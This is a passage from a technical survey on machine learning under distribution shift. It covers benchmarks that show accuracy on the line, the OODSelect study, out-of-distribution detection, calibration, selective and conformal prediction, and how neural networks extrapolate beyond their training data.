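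Many researchers took accuracy on the line as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. If models gained accuracy in training mainly by exploiting such correlations, the most accurate ones should do worst in a new domain, and the line should slope downwards. Miller and colleagues concluded more narrowly that better in-distribution performance reliably improves out-of-distribution performance on these shifts, but left open whether it is the only or the best way to improve it.

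### When a test domain can expose a spurious feature

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most test domains do not contain the shifts that would make spurious features harmful, and that accuracy on the line is a symptom of this. They call such benchmarks misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives the condition for a suitable test domain, which is that the non-causal correlation must either reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

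The earlier example with one cause and one effect shows why a small change is not enough. In that example, $Y := X_1 + U$ and $X_2 := bY + V$, with $b=1$ in training. Three models put different weights $w$ on the unstable feature $X_2$ and $1-w$ on the cause $X_1$.

| Weight on $X_2$ | Error in training ($b=1$) | Error in a domain with $b=0.75$ | Error in a domain with $b=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
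| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 3.50 |

At $b=0.75$ the correlation is weaker than in training, but the models rank in the same order, with the causal predictor last. A benchmark built on this domain would show accuracy on the line, and a method that correctly dropped $X_2$ would appear to fail. At $b=-1$ the ranking reverses.

The table compares models that differ only in how much they use $X_2$. Real collections of models also differ in how well they have learned the stable features, which makes the slope of the line more positive in every domain. For instance, a half-trained model that predicts $0.5X_1$ has an error of 1.25 in all three domains, which is worse than the causal predictor's. If most of the models in a study differ in this way, the overall trend can be positive even at $b=-1$. An upward line is therefore good evidence that better models tend to do better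 in that test domain, but weaker evidence that no spurious feature hurts performance there.

Coloured MNIST meets the condition, because the link between colour and label reverses in the test domain. Whether a test domain is suitable also depends on the training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds another domain to this task. Accuracy in the reversed domain stayed far below accuracy in the other domains when colour in the added domain usually agreed with the label, but most of the gap disappeared when the added domain also had a reversed correlation.

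Zhou and colleagues group Coloured MNIST with Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of face photographs in which hair colour correlates with sex. In all three, a simple spurious signal shifts strongly, whereas they describe the shifts in DomainBed's other datasets as typically subtle and spread over many features. *OoD Bench* (2022) had already made a similar distinction between diversity shift, in which the test domain looks different, and correlation shift, in which a feature's relation to the label changes. It places PACS and VLCS mainly under diversity shift and Coloured MNIST under correlation shift. Switching from photographs to sketches, for example, changes how a dog looks but does not make a feature that indicated "dog" indicate "horse".

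Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked the leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change correlations without researchers having to design the change. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives a medical example. A model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A test that reveals this problem would need patients who had not yet been treated. Data from a second hospital would not reveal it if most patients with a collapsed lung there also had a tube, however different the scanners were.

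### Searching for the examples that better models get wrong

Such patients may already be present in a test set but too few to affect its average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for them without labels for the groups:

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models per task on the same training domains, varying the architecture, the pretraining and the settings.
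2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, and record which examples in the new domain it classifies correctly.
3. Divide the models at random, with 60% for the search, 20% for choosing the search settings and 20% for the final test.
4. Fix a subset size $S$ and search for the examples on which higher accuracy in the training domains goes with lower accuracy in the new one.
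5. Calculate the correlation on that subset for the models kept for the final test.

There are far too many subsets to try each one, so the search gives every example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(a,\,a'(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

Here $a$ lists the models' accuracies in the training domains and $a'(s)$ lists their accuracies on the weighted examples, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$.

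The search for a suitable subset succeeds only if models that do better in the training domains misclassify some examples that weaker models get right. If the better models also got all of those examples right, no subset could have a negative correlation.

The largest subset, relative to its test set, came from a chest X-ray task in which a model decides whether an image shows any abnormality. The models were trained on four collections of X-rays and tested on a fifth from a different institution. The correlation between accuracy on the four collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86 across all 71,433 images in the fifth, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them (77%). The paper's appendix gives −0.46 for a subset of that size, so the direction of the reversal is more certain than its strength.

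Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as an inverse line. The next table uses the appendix figures to show the largest subset that met this threshold in each test set. The last column correlates the models' ranks instead of their accuracies, which reduces the influence of a few extreme models.

| New domain | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
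|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new institution | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumours, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, new photograph collection | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumours, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, new camera location | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
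| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The paper says that its conclusions are the same with rank correlations. That is true for the X-rays, but at hospital 5 and on PACS the rank correlation is positive on the subsets in the table. Smaller subsets do reverse the ranking at hospital 5, where the rank correlation is −0.71 for 15,000 images. On PACS, the ranking reverses only with subsets of 10 or 20 sketches, which fits the idea that a change of style is mainly a diversity shift.

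The tumour results also complicate the exception Miller and colleagues found. The accuracies at hospital 5 have a correlation of 0.80 over all images, but the rank correlation is only 0.48. A few very weak or very strong models can produce a high correlation even when the order of the rest is hard to predict.

### What the controls rule out

A search through thousands of examples could find a negative correlation by chance. Such a correlation should vanish in models that were not used in the search, but this one persisted. Because random splits put closely related models, such as two sizes of the same network, in both the search and the final test, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also ran tests that used different families of architecture for each. Separating the families weakened the correlation in the X-ray task but did not remove it.

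Random subsets behaved like the full test set. For 5,000 X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 when the images were chosen at random and −0.98 when OODSelect chose them. Choosing the images least like the training data, as measured by CLIP's features, also tended to give positive correlations. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't explain why better models do worse on the examples OODSelect picks.

A further control used the examples that the most models got wrong. The paper reports correlations near zero for these and concludes that OODSelect does more than collect difficult examples. This comparison is uninformative for the smallest subsets, because if no model gets any example right, there is no variation to correlate. Some larger subsets of difficult examples did show negative correlations, of −0.40 for 5,000 X-rays and −0.51 for 500 images at hospital 5. OODSelect's subsets of the same sizes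 had correlations of −0.98 and −0.87, so difficulty explains at most part of the effect.

Wrong labels in the test set are harder to dismiss. Suppose some images in a yes-or-no task have the wrong label. A model that recognises the true condition 70% of the time would score 30% on those images, and one that recognises it 90% of the time would score 10%. The better model scores lower on them without using any spurious feature, and the same would happen with unseen models of any architecture.

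One of the paper's side experiments offers some evidence against this explanation. Vision-language models not trained on the tasks showed positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tumour images. If wrong labels dominated the subsets, better vision-language models should have done worse on them too, provided that they could do the task at all. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against taking the result as proof that these models are robust. The training domains and the new domain are all out-of-distribution for a model that trained on none of them, and all in-distribution if the public datasets were in its training data.

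*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy training labels combined with nuisance features can also be enough to make in-distribution and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. When the two are negatively correlated, something models learn in the training domains hurts their accuracy on these examples, but a spurious correlation is only one possible cause.

The size of a subset also doesn't show how many X-rays better models do worse on. A subset of 77% can include many X-rays that all models classify equally well, because these don't affect the direction of the trend. The correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy changes, either. Suppose a better model gains 20 points on the 23% of X-rays outside the subset and loses two points on the rest. Its overall accuracy rises by about three points, and the subset can still have a correlation close to −1.

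### Whether such a subset could occur in use

On this view, the full test set is the better guide to deployment, because a hospital's patients are not selected by an algorithm for being difficult for good models. A correlation that helps across the full test set is therefore not spurious in any sense that matters. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues respond that average performance over broad data is too narrow a measure of harm. For example, a correlation between occupation and gender may be present in the training data and nearly everywhere a recommendation system operates. A model that uses it will score well in new domains but give poor recommendations to people who do not fit the pattern.

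This answer is convincing when the subset corresponds to a recognisable group. In Terra Incognita, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones tend to show bobcats in the centre of the frame by daylight. A camera on a path that animals use mostly at night could easily produce mostly images like the selected ones, and a biologist choosing a model for that site would want to know that the usual ranking might not apply.

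In the other datasets, the selected subsets are less clearly linked to a recognisable group. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would explain, so the search tends to select similar examples, but the overlap does not identify what they have in common. Among the X-rays, one category of pleural disease, which affects the lining of the lungs, was present in 68% of the selected subset and 61% of images overall. With so many images, even a small difference would be statistically significant, and this one is too small to explain a reversal by itself. The researchers also had AI models describe how the selected pictures differed from the rest. VLCS shows birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, but one description of its selected pictures was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers concede that this approach did not give robust results.

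They add that people may be unable to perceive some of the features involved. For instance, AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and nobody yet knows how. That is a fair reason not to require a description in every case, but without one, a developer can't tell whether a particular hospital will see many such patients. The most direct check would be to form a hypothesis about what the subset has in common, such as being infrared images, then collect new data of that kind and see whether the models' ranking still reverses.

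Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write in their conference proceedings abstract that accuracy on the line "can be" an artefact of aggregation, but in another version of the paper they write that it "is often" one. The evidence supports "can be" better, given the PACS result and the remaining doubts about labels.

### What this means for ERM's scores

ERM's results on DomainBed and WILDS validly measure its average or worst-group performance in those test domains. A developer deploying a model in a hospital similar to the benchmark's test hospital still has good reason to start with well-tuned ERM. The results are much weaker evidence that ERM avoids spurious features, or that methods designed to remove them do not work, because a model may score higher in many of these test domains by keeping such features.

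The results on toxic comments can depend heavily on the measure. Over all the comments, the correlation between the two accuracies is a high 0.98, but WILDS scores this task by the worst demographic group, and on that measure Group DRO clearly beat ERM. Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues also found spurious correlations to be a concern in this dataset. For a similar reason, they advise against averaging over datasets. In DomainBed's average, for example, Coloured MNIST counts for one seventh of the score, so six datasets with other kinds of shift can outweigh it.

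None of this shows that causal or invariant methods would win on better benchmarks. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy in the training domains, IRM did no better than ERM even on Coloured MNIST. The OODSelect study varied architectures, pretraining and settings, but did not compare training objectives such as IRM and ERM. Others can test methods on the subsets it released. Such tests will need care because the examples were chosen for the study's models having failed on them, so a method might score well merely by behaving differently from those models.

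Spurious correlations also make it harder to predict a model's performance. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that estimate performance on new data without using labels. The algorithms failed on datasets whose groups combined a class with a strongly correlated attribute. To check whether the division into groups caused the failure, *ODP-Bench* applied five of the algorithms separately to each class in PACS, which had no such correlation. The average rank correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79.

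The same difficulty affects model selection. Choosing the model with the best validation score in the training domains is sensible where accuracy on the line holds, but tends to select one of the worst models on a subset with an inverse line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues therefore recommend considering other selection criteria when the evaluation does not reflect the intended use, though a developer with no data from the affected conditions has little to base such criteria on.

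## Detecting when a model should not be trusted

Even when developers cannot rule out that a model relies on spurious features, they can try to detect when it is likely to be wrong. Some methods score each input and flag those whose score crosses a threshold. Others compare a batch of inputs with the training data. Neither approach needs labels from the new domain, so a hospital could use either from the first day it runs the model.

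### Scores for a single input

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a number $z_k$, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The largest probability is the confidence. Low confidence often marks a hard case, but confidence can also be high on an unfamiliar input. Ziomek and colleagues point out that a common type of network tends to extrapolate in a straight line outside the training data, so a very unusual input can push the logits far apart. With two classes, logits that differ by 2 give a confidence of 88%, and logits that differ by 10 give 99.995%.

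Disagreement within an ensemble of networks can show that a prediction is unreliable. Developers train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. If one network predicts a 95% probability of disease and another predicts 5%, their average is 50%, the same as if both had predicted 50%. Measuring disagreement distinguishes the two cases. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble without training several networks, by running one network many times with random units switched off. Networks trained on the same data can still make the same mistake, so low disagreement does not guarantee a correct prediction.

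Distance from the training data does not depend on the predicted class at all. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the features that a network computes for input $x$, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance matrix of those features over the training set. The Mahalanobis distance, in its squared form, is

$$D(x) = (\Phi(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\Phi(x)-\mu).$$

The inverse covariance gives a deviation more weight in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose two features, such as standardised height and weight, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A person two units above average on both has a distance of 4.2, but someone two units above average in height and two below in weight has a distance of 80, although neither value is unusual by itself.

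A model does not necessarily get an unusual input wrong. Ziomek and colleagues measured the rank correlation between this distance and the model's loss on nine problems. The correlation was always positive, but it ranged from 0.08 for predicting a ship's engine power to 0.49 for a task on photographs of faces. At the lower end, the distance is almost no help in deciding whether to trust a particular prediction.

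### Which score works best

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared about 20 out-of-distribution detection scores on two kinds of image classifier: a convolutional network trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training set in CLIP's feature space. The training sets had 10 to 200 classes.

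Scores based on the predicted probabilities were best at finding ordinary mistakes on familiar data for both networks. Under larger shifts, the convolutional network needed scores that use the geometry of the features, such as how close an input is to training examples, to a typical member of its class or to the boundary between classes. The best scores for the transformer under these shifts were GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, and a score that measures how badly a compressed description of the training features reproduces the new input's features. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier describe the transformer result inconsistently. In their abstract, they name these two scores as the reliable ones under stronger shifts, but in their conclusion they describe the probability scores as competitive throughout.

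Monte Carlo dropout helped when there were many classes. The best result with dropout beat the best result without it in all nine tests for the 200-class training set, but in only one of nine for the 10-class set. A developer therefore cannot pick a score from a published ranking without checking that the ranking used a similar network and number of classes.

The unfamiliar images in this study belonged to none of the classes the network was trained on, so rejecting them was always right. But a scan from a new hospital still shows a healthy or a sick patient, and the model may well classify it correctly.

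### Calibration

A threshold on confidence is easier to set if the confidence means what it appears to mean. A model is calibrated if, among predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|,$$

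where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. If a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, and makes 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, its ECE is $0.6\times0.10 + 0.4\times0 = 0.06$. The result depends on the choice of bins. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, avoids bins but also reflects accuracy. Good calibration alone does not make a model useful, since one that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated.

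Temperature scaling, the standard correction, divides all the logits by a constant $T$ that developers choose on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it, but the predicted class stays the same.

Distribution shift usually makes models overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the harm to calibration depends on whether a model is already overconfident before the shift. Older networks were overconfident on ImageNet and became more so on shifted versions of it. Three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet, so moderate shifts brought them closer to calibration. On a later collection of ImageNet photographs, expected calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

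This has an awkward consequence for temperature scaling. Correcting an underconfident model on familiar data removes the margin that would have protected it under shift. With the strongest corruptions, temperature scaling left EVA's ECE 0.034 higher than if nobody had recalibrated it. Results from Ziomek and colleagues fit the same explanation:

| Network and data | Temperature scaling | ECE, familiar images | ECE, strongest corruptions |
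|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | No | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Yes | 0.034 | 0.101 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | No | 0.063 | 0.288 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Yes | 0.041 | 0.225 |

Temperature scaling sometimes fails to improve calibration under distribution shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that fitting it on clean satellite images changed one model's expected calibration error (ECE) under heavy cloud only from 0.400 to 0.403.

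Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, looked for ways to improve calibration under shift, using 420 networks and eight tasks, including mammograms and wildlife photographs. For single networks, the most reliable method was to add irrelevant photographs of textures to the recalibration data. About one for every ten ordinary images was enough, even for medical scans, but adding them often worsened calibration on familiar data. Ensembles also improved calibration under shift, especially when their members started from broadly pretrained networks. For ensembles, though, adding the texture photographs often did harm.

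### Selective prediction

Selective prediction lets a model decline to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, pair a classifier $f$ with a selection function $g$ that equals 1 when the confidence reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Two quantities describe the result, the share of cases answered and the error rate on them:

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi}.$$

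The threshold was set on about 5,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and tested on about 5,000 others. In the table below, the last column is the product of the two measured rates, and the bottom row uses the network's overall accuracy of 93.5%.

| Maximum error requested | Share answered | Error on those answered | Wrong answers per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 7 |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 13 |
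| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 23 |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 47 |
| None | 100% | 6.5% | 65 |

Passing the 40 least certain images in every 1,000 to a person avoids 18 errors, or one for every 2.2 images. Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% avoids another 39 errors but passes on 174 more images, or 4.4 for each error avoided. The stricter limit is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than about four human checks.

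The method guarantees, with a probability that the user chooses (99.9% in these tests), that the true error on answered cases stays below the limit, provided that new images come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. Under shift, the same threshold may make the model decline too often or answer inputs that it should have declined, according to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). Declining is still valuable in theory because, as *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains, no method can guarantee accuracy under arbitrary shift unless it makes assumptions about the shift or can decline to answer.

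### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and promises that the set will contain the right one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. For a 90% target and 99 calibration patients, it works like this:

1. Give each calibration patient a score that says how badly the model fits the true label, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that label.
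2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new patient, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The guarantee is $P(Y\in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$, here with $\alpha = 0.1$. It holds however bad the model is, as long as the new patient comes from the same distribution as the others. The score of the patient's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time. If the model is bad, the sets are large. The guarantee applies to the average over all patients, so coverage can be lower for some groups.

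The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the calibration and new patients arrive carries no information. If the new patients come from a different distribution, their scores may cluster at the high end. Correia and Louizos measured the effect with a 90% target. The last column shows how large the sets would have been if they had calibrated on labelled images from the new distribution.

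| New images | Coverage | Labels per set | Labels per set for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife at new cameras | 80% | 24 | 52 |
| ImageNet-C, mildest | 79% | 2.7 | 11 |
| ImageNet-C, middle | 59% | 3.3 | 80 |
| ImageNet-C, strongest | 30% | 3.3 | 339 |

The sets hardly grew as the images got worse, so a user would have had little warning. Restoring the coverage would not have made the model useful again, because a user can learn very little from a set of 339 labels out of 1,000.

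A coverage guarantee can still hold if developers know the shift. Under pure covariate shift, they can weight the calibration examples by importance, so that those most typical of the new domain count more, and set the threshold from the weighted scores. The true weights return coverage to the target, but estimated weights are less reliable. On the strongest corruptions, they raised coverage only from 30% to 48%. On wildlife photographs, Correia and Louizos found almost no gain, whereas in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026), with other cameras and an 80% target, weighted methods met the target on average.

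A bound on the shift also gives a guarantee, though a weaker one. Coverage can fall by no more than the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If that distance is at most 0.05, a 90% guarantee becomes an 85% guarantee. Estimating the distance is impractical without knowing both distributions. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proves bounds that apply when the features within each class move only a limited distance. Its method recovers some of the lost coverage by returning larger prediction sets.

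*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods for predicting intervals on seven engineering datasets. The hardest shifts included concrete older than any tested specimen and a type of engine fault absent from the training data. With a 95% coverage target and no shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, average coverage was between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. Intervals based on decision trees covered too few cases because they stopped changing beyond the training range, whereas ensembles ranked their errors correctly but made the intervals too narrow.

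The twelfth method, a weighted conformal method that could abstain, did so on 85% of the hard cases. This is reasonable, because the calibration data contained almost nothing similar to those cases, and the method abstained just as often with exact weights. But on the concrete data, only 67% of the intervals it gave contained the true value. It also cannot detect a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, since its weights depend only on the inputs.

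If labels arrive after each prediction, an online version of conformal prediction can keep adjusting its threshold. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this works even under arbitrary, unknown shift, but guarantees coverage only on average over the whole stream. A hospital could therefore meet its coverage target for the year but fall below it in some months.

### Testing a batch of inputs

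A batch of inputs can reveal a change that no single input shows. One way to detect such a change is to train a classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. If the classifier does better than chance on held-out examples, the two distributions differ. Another way is to measure the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets of inputs, the distance that some feature-matching methods use as a penalty, and check whether it is larger than sampling noise would explain.

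These tests detect shift, which may or may not be harmful. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020 and tested them on data from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Batch tests found a shift in all eight tasks, but conformal coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77 percentage points, and the rank correlation between this loss and the size of the detected shift was at most 0.19. The loss correlated more strongly, at 0.83, with the share of a model's feature importance that belonged to its most important feature. That figure comes from only eight tasks, and the correlation was much weaker for random forests and neural networks.

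A more ambitious goal is to estimate accuracy in the new domain directly. *ODP-Bench*, released in October 2025, compares ten algorithms for this on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. One of the best, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples above it matches the model's validation accuracy. If the model is 85% accurate, 85% of validation examples are above the threshold. The predicted accuracy in the new domain is the share of new examples above that threshold. Difference of confidences estimates accuracy from the change in average confidence, and the agreement method estimates it from how often different models give the same answer.

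The table shows rank correlations between predicted and true performance across models. The last three test sets each contain only the group on which models usually do worst, such as blond men, and therefore only one class. Some algorithms need several classes, so the last column averages only the five that do not.

| New data | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Average of five |
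|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| PACS, new style | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Tumours, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | −0.26 |
| Waterbirds, water birds on land | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Chest X-rays, ill women | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.50 |

The algorithms work well on artificial corruptions, where most earlier studies had tested them, and poorly where a spurious correlation is strong. *ODP-Bench* suggests overconfidence as the reason. For example, a network that has learned to associate blond hair with women confidently classifies blond men as not blond. Difference of confidences did well on Waterbirds but ranked the X-ray models in almost the reverse order, and a developer without labels could not know which result to expect. Some of the variation in the results is noise,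 since the CelebA test set has only 180 images. The failure on tumour images shows that these algorithms can also fail on a benchmark that was not built around a spurious attribute.

### The blind spot for reversed correlations

Coloured MNIST shows why such failures are hard to avoid. Colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training domains but only 10% in the test domain, while shape agrees in 75% of cases in all three. Each of the four kinds of image (a low or high digit, in red or green) makes up at least 16% of the training data, so the test domain contains no new kinds of image.

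A hypothetical model has learned the exact frequencies in the pooled training data. When shape and colour point to the same label, it predicts that label with 94% confidence. When they conflict, it follows the colour with 65% confidence. The values in the table follow from these figures. For selective prediction, the model answers only when shape and colour agree. The conformal sets have a target coverage of 90%.

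| | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Images whose shape and colour conflict | 32.5% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 85% | 74% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 10% |
| Share answered with selective prediction | 67.5% | 30% |
| Accuracy on those answered | 94% | 25% |
| Coverage of conformal sets | 96% | 78% |

Average confidence falls by 11 points while accuracy falls by 75. Selective prediction also fails, because the model is wrong on three quarters of the test images it is most confident about. Coverage holds up better only because the prediction set for every conflicting image contains both labels and therefore always includes the correct one.

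A better score would not help, because a red 3 is the same picture in both domains. Any score that depends only on the picture will therefore be the same in both, whether it measures confidence, disagreement or Mahalanobis distance. A rule that flagged every conflicting image would raise a false alarm on a third of ordinary data and still miss the matching images. The X-ray model that relied on chest tubes has the same weakness if its training data included some untreated patients, because each new untreated patient then resembles patients in that data.

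A batch test could detect this shift. Among 100 images from the training domains, about 32 should have conflicting shape and colour, give or take 5, compared with about 70 among 100 from the test domain. The test has to consider shape and colour together. Half the images are red and half the digits are low in both the training and test domains, so checking each feature separately would not reveal the shift.

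The alarm would not show how much harm to expect. If conflicting images had become more common but each kind of image kept its old relation to the label, the model's accuracy would be 74%, equal to its average confidence. If the colours had reversed, its accuracy would be 10%. The unlabelled images would be the same in both cases, but twenty labels would be enough to distinguish the cases, since the model would get about 15 right in the first and two in the second.

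Even a batch test cannot detect some shifts. Suppose that shape agreed with the label 85% of the time and colour only 75%, the reverse of their reliability in the pooled training data. The mix of the four kinds of image would not change, and the model's average confidence would stay at 85% while its accuracy fell to 75%. Detecting this drop would require labels, and it would take about 200 of them to distinguish 75% from 85% with any certainty.

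## Falling back to a safer prediction

Detecting that an input is unfamiliar does not determine what to predict for it. A network returns some output for any input, so it already has a kind of default prediction. Whether that default is reasonable depends on how the network extrapolates, and researchers have reported several quite different patterns.

### What networks do unaided

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The function such a network learns is made of straight pieces. Beyond the training data, nothing makes the function bend, so it continues in a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that in two-layer networks, the prediction quickly becomes linear along any line leading away from the origin.

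Suppose a network learns $y=x^2$ from values of $x$ between −3 and 3. The slope at 3 is 6, so beyond that point the network roughly follows the line $6x-9$. This gives 27 instead of 36 at $x=6$, and 1,191 instead of 40,000 at $x=200$. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks on this task in *Exactness at Inference*. A network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLUs common in transformers, returned about 1,100 at $x=200$. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs have fixed limits, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A ReLU network can extrapolate almost perfectly if the target is made of straight pieces, as $|x|$ is, and the training data include the corner.

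The straight line is too low for $x^2$, but it would be far too extreme for a quantity that levels off. Layer normalisation prevents this by rescaling the values in a layer to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a larger input doubles all the values, it also doubles their spread, so dividing by the spread cancels the increase. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded for every input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit.

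They also trained networks of ordinary size to predict a structural property of small proteins, then tested them on proteins with a larger surface. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for networks without it. On small proteins the figures were 60% and 58%, so testing only on small proteins would hardly have revealed the difference.

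*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studied networks with high-dimensional inputs, mostly images. Across eight datasets, as inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the constant prediction with the lowest average training loss. For a classifier, this constant is the frequency of each class, and for regression with squared error, it is the average label.

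Their explanation is that each layer's weights respond mainly to directions that are common in the training data. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed bias terms dominate the output. Together, those terms come close to the best constant prediction. There were exceptions. Images altered to fool a network produced larger features, and speckled noise on photographs of faces raised the predicted age, perhaps because the network treated rough texture as wrinkles.

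In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher trained small transformers to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. For straight lines with coefficients between −1 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.000009. With coefficients between −10 and 10, it was 27, while always predicting zero would have given an error of about 44. Least squares made no error on the same examples, since two points determine a line.

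Part of the cause is a final normalisation step, which puts upper and lower limits on the output. But a transformer trained without that step had an error of 36, so the calculation was wrong even without the limits. Attention, which weighs the examples in the prompt, also narrowed. For distant inputs, the first layer spread its weight over the equivalent of fewer than two positions.

| Network | What changes | Typical output |
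|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with few inputs and no normalisation | Inputs become larger | Continues in a straight line |
| The same network with layer normalisation | Inputs become larger | Levels off |
| Image or text network | Inputs show unfamiliar patterns | Often drifts towards the best constant |
| Small transformer inferring a rule from examples | Inputs or coefficients become larger | Stops at a fixed limit |

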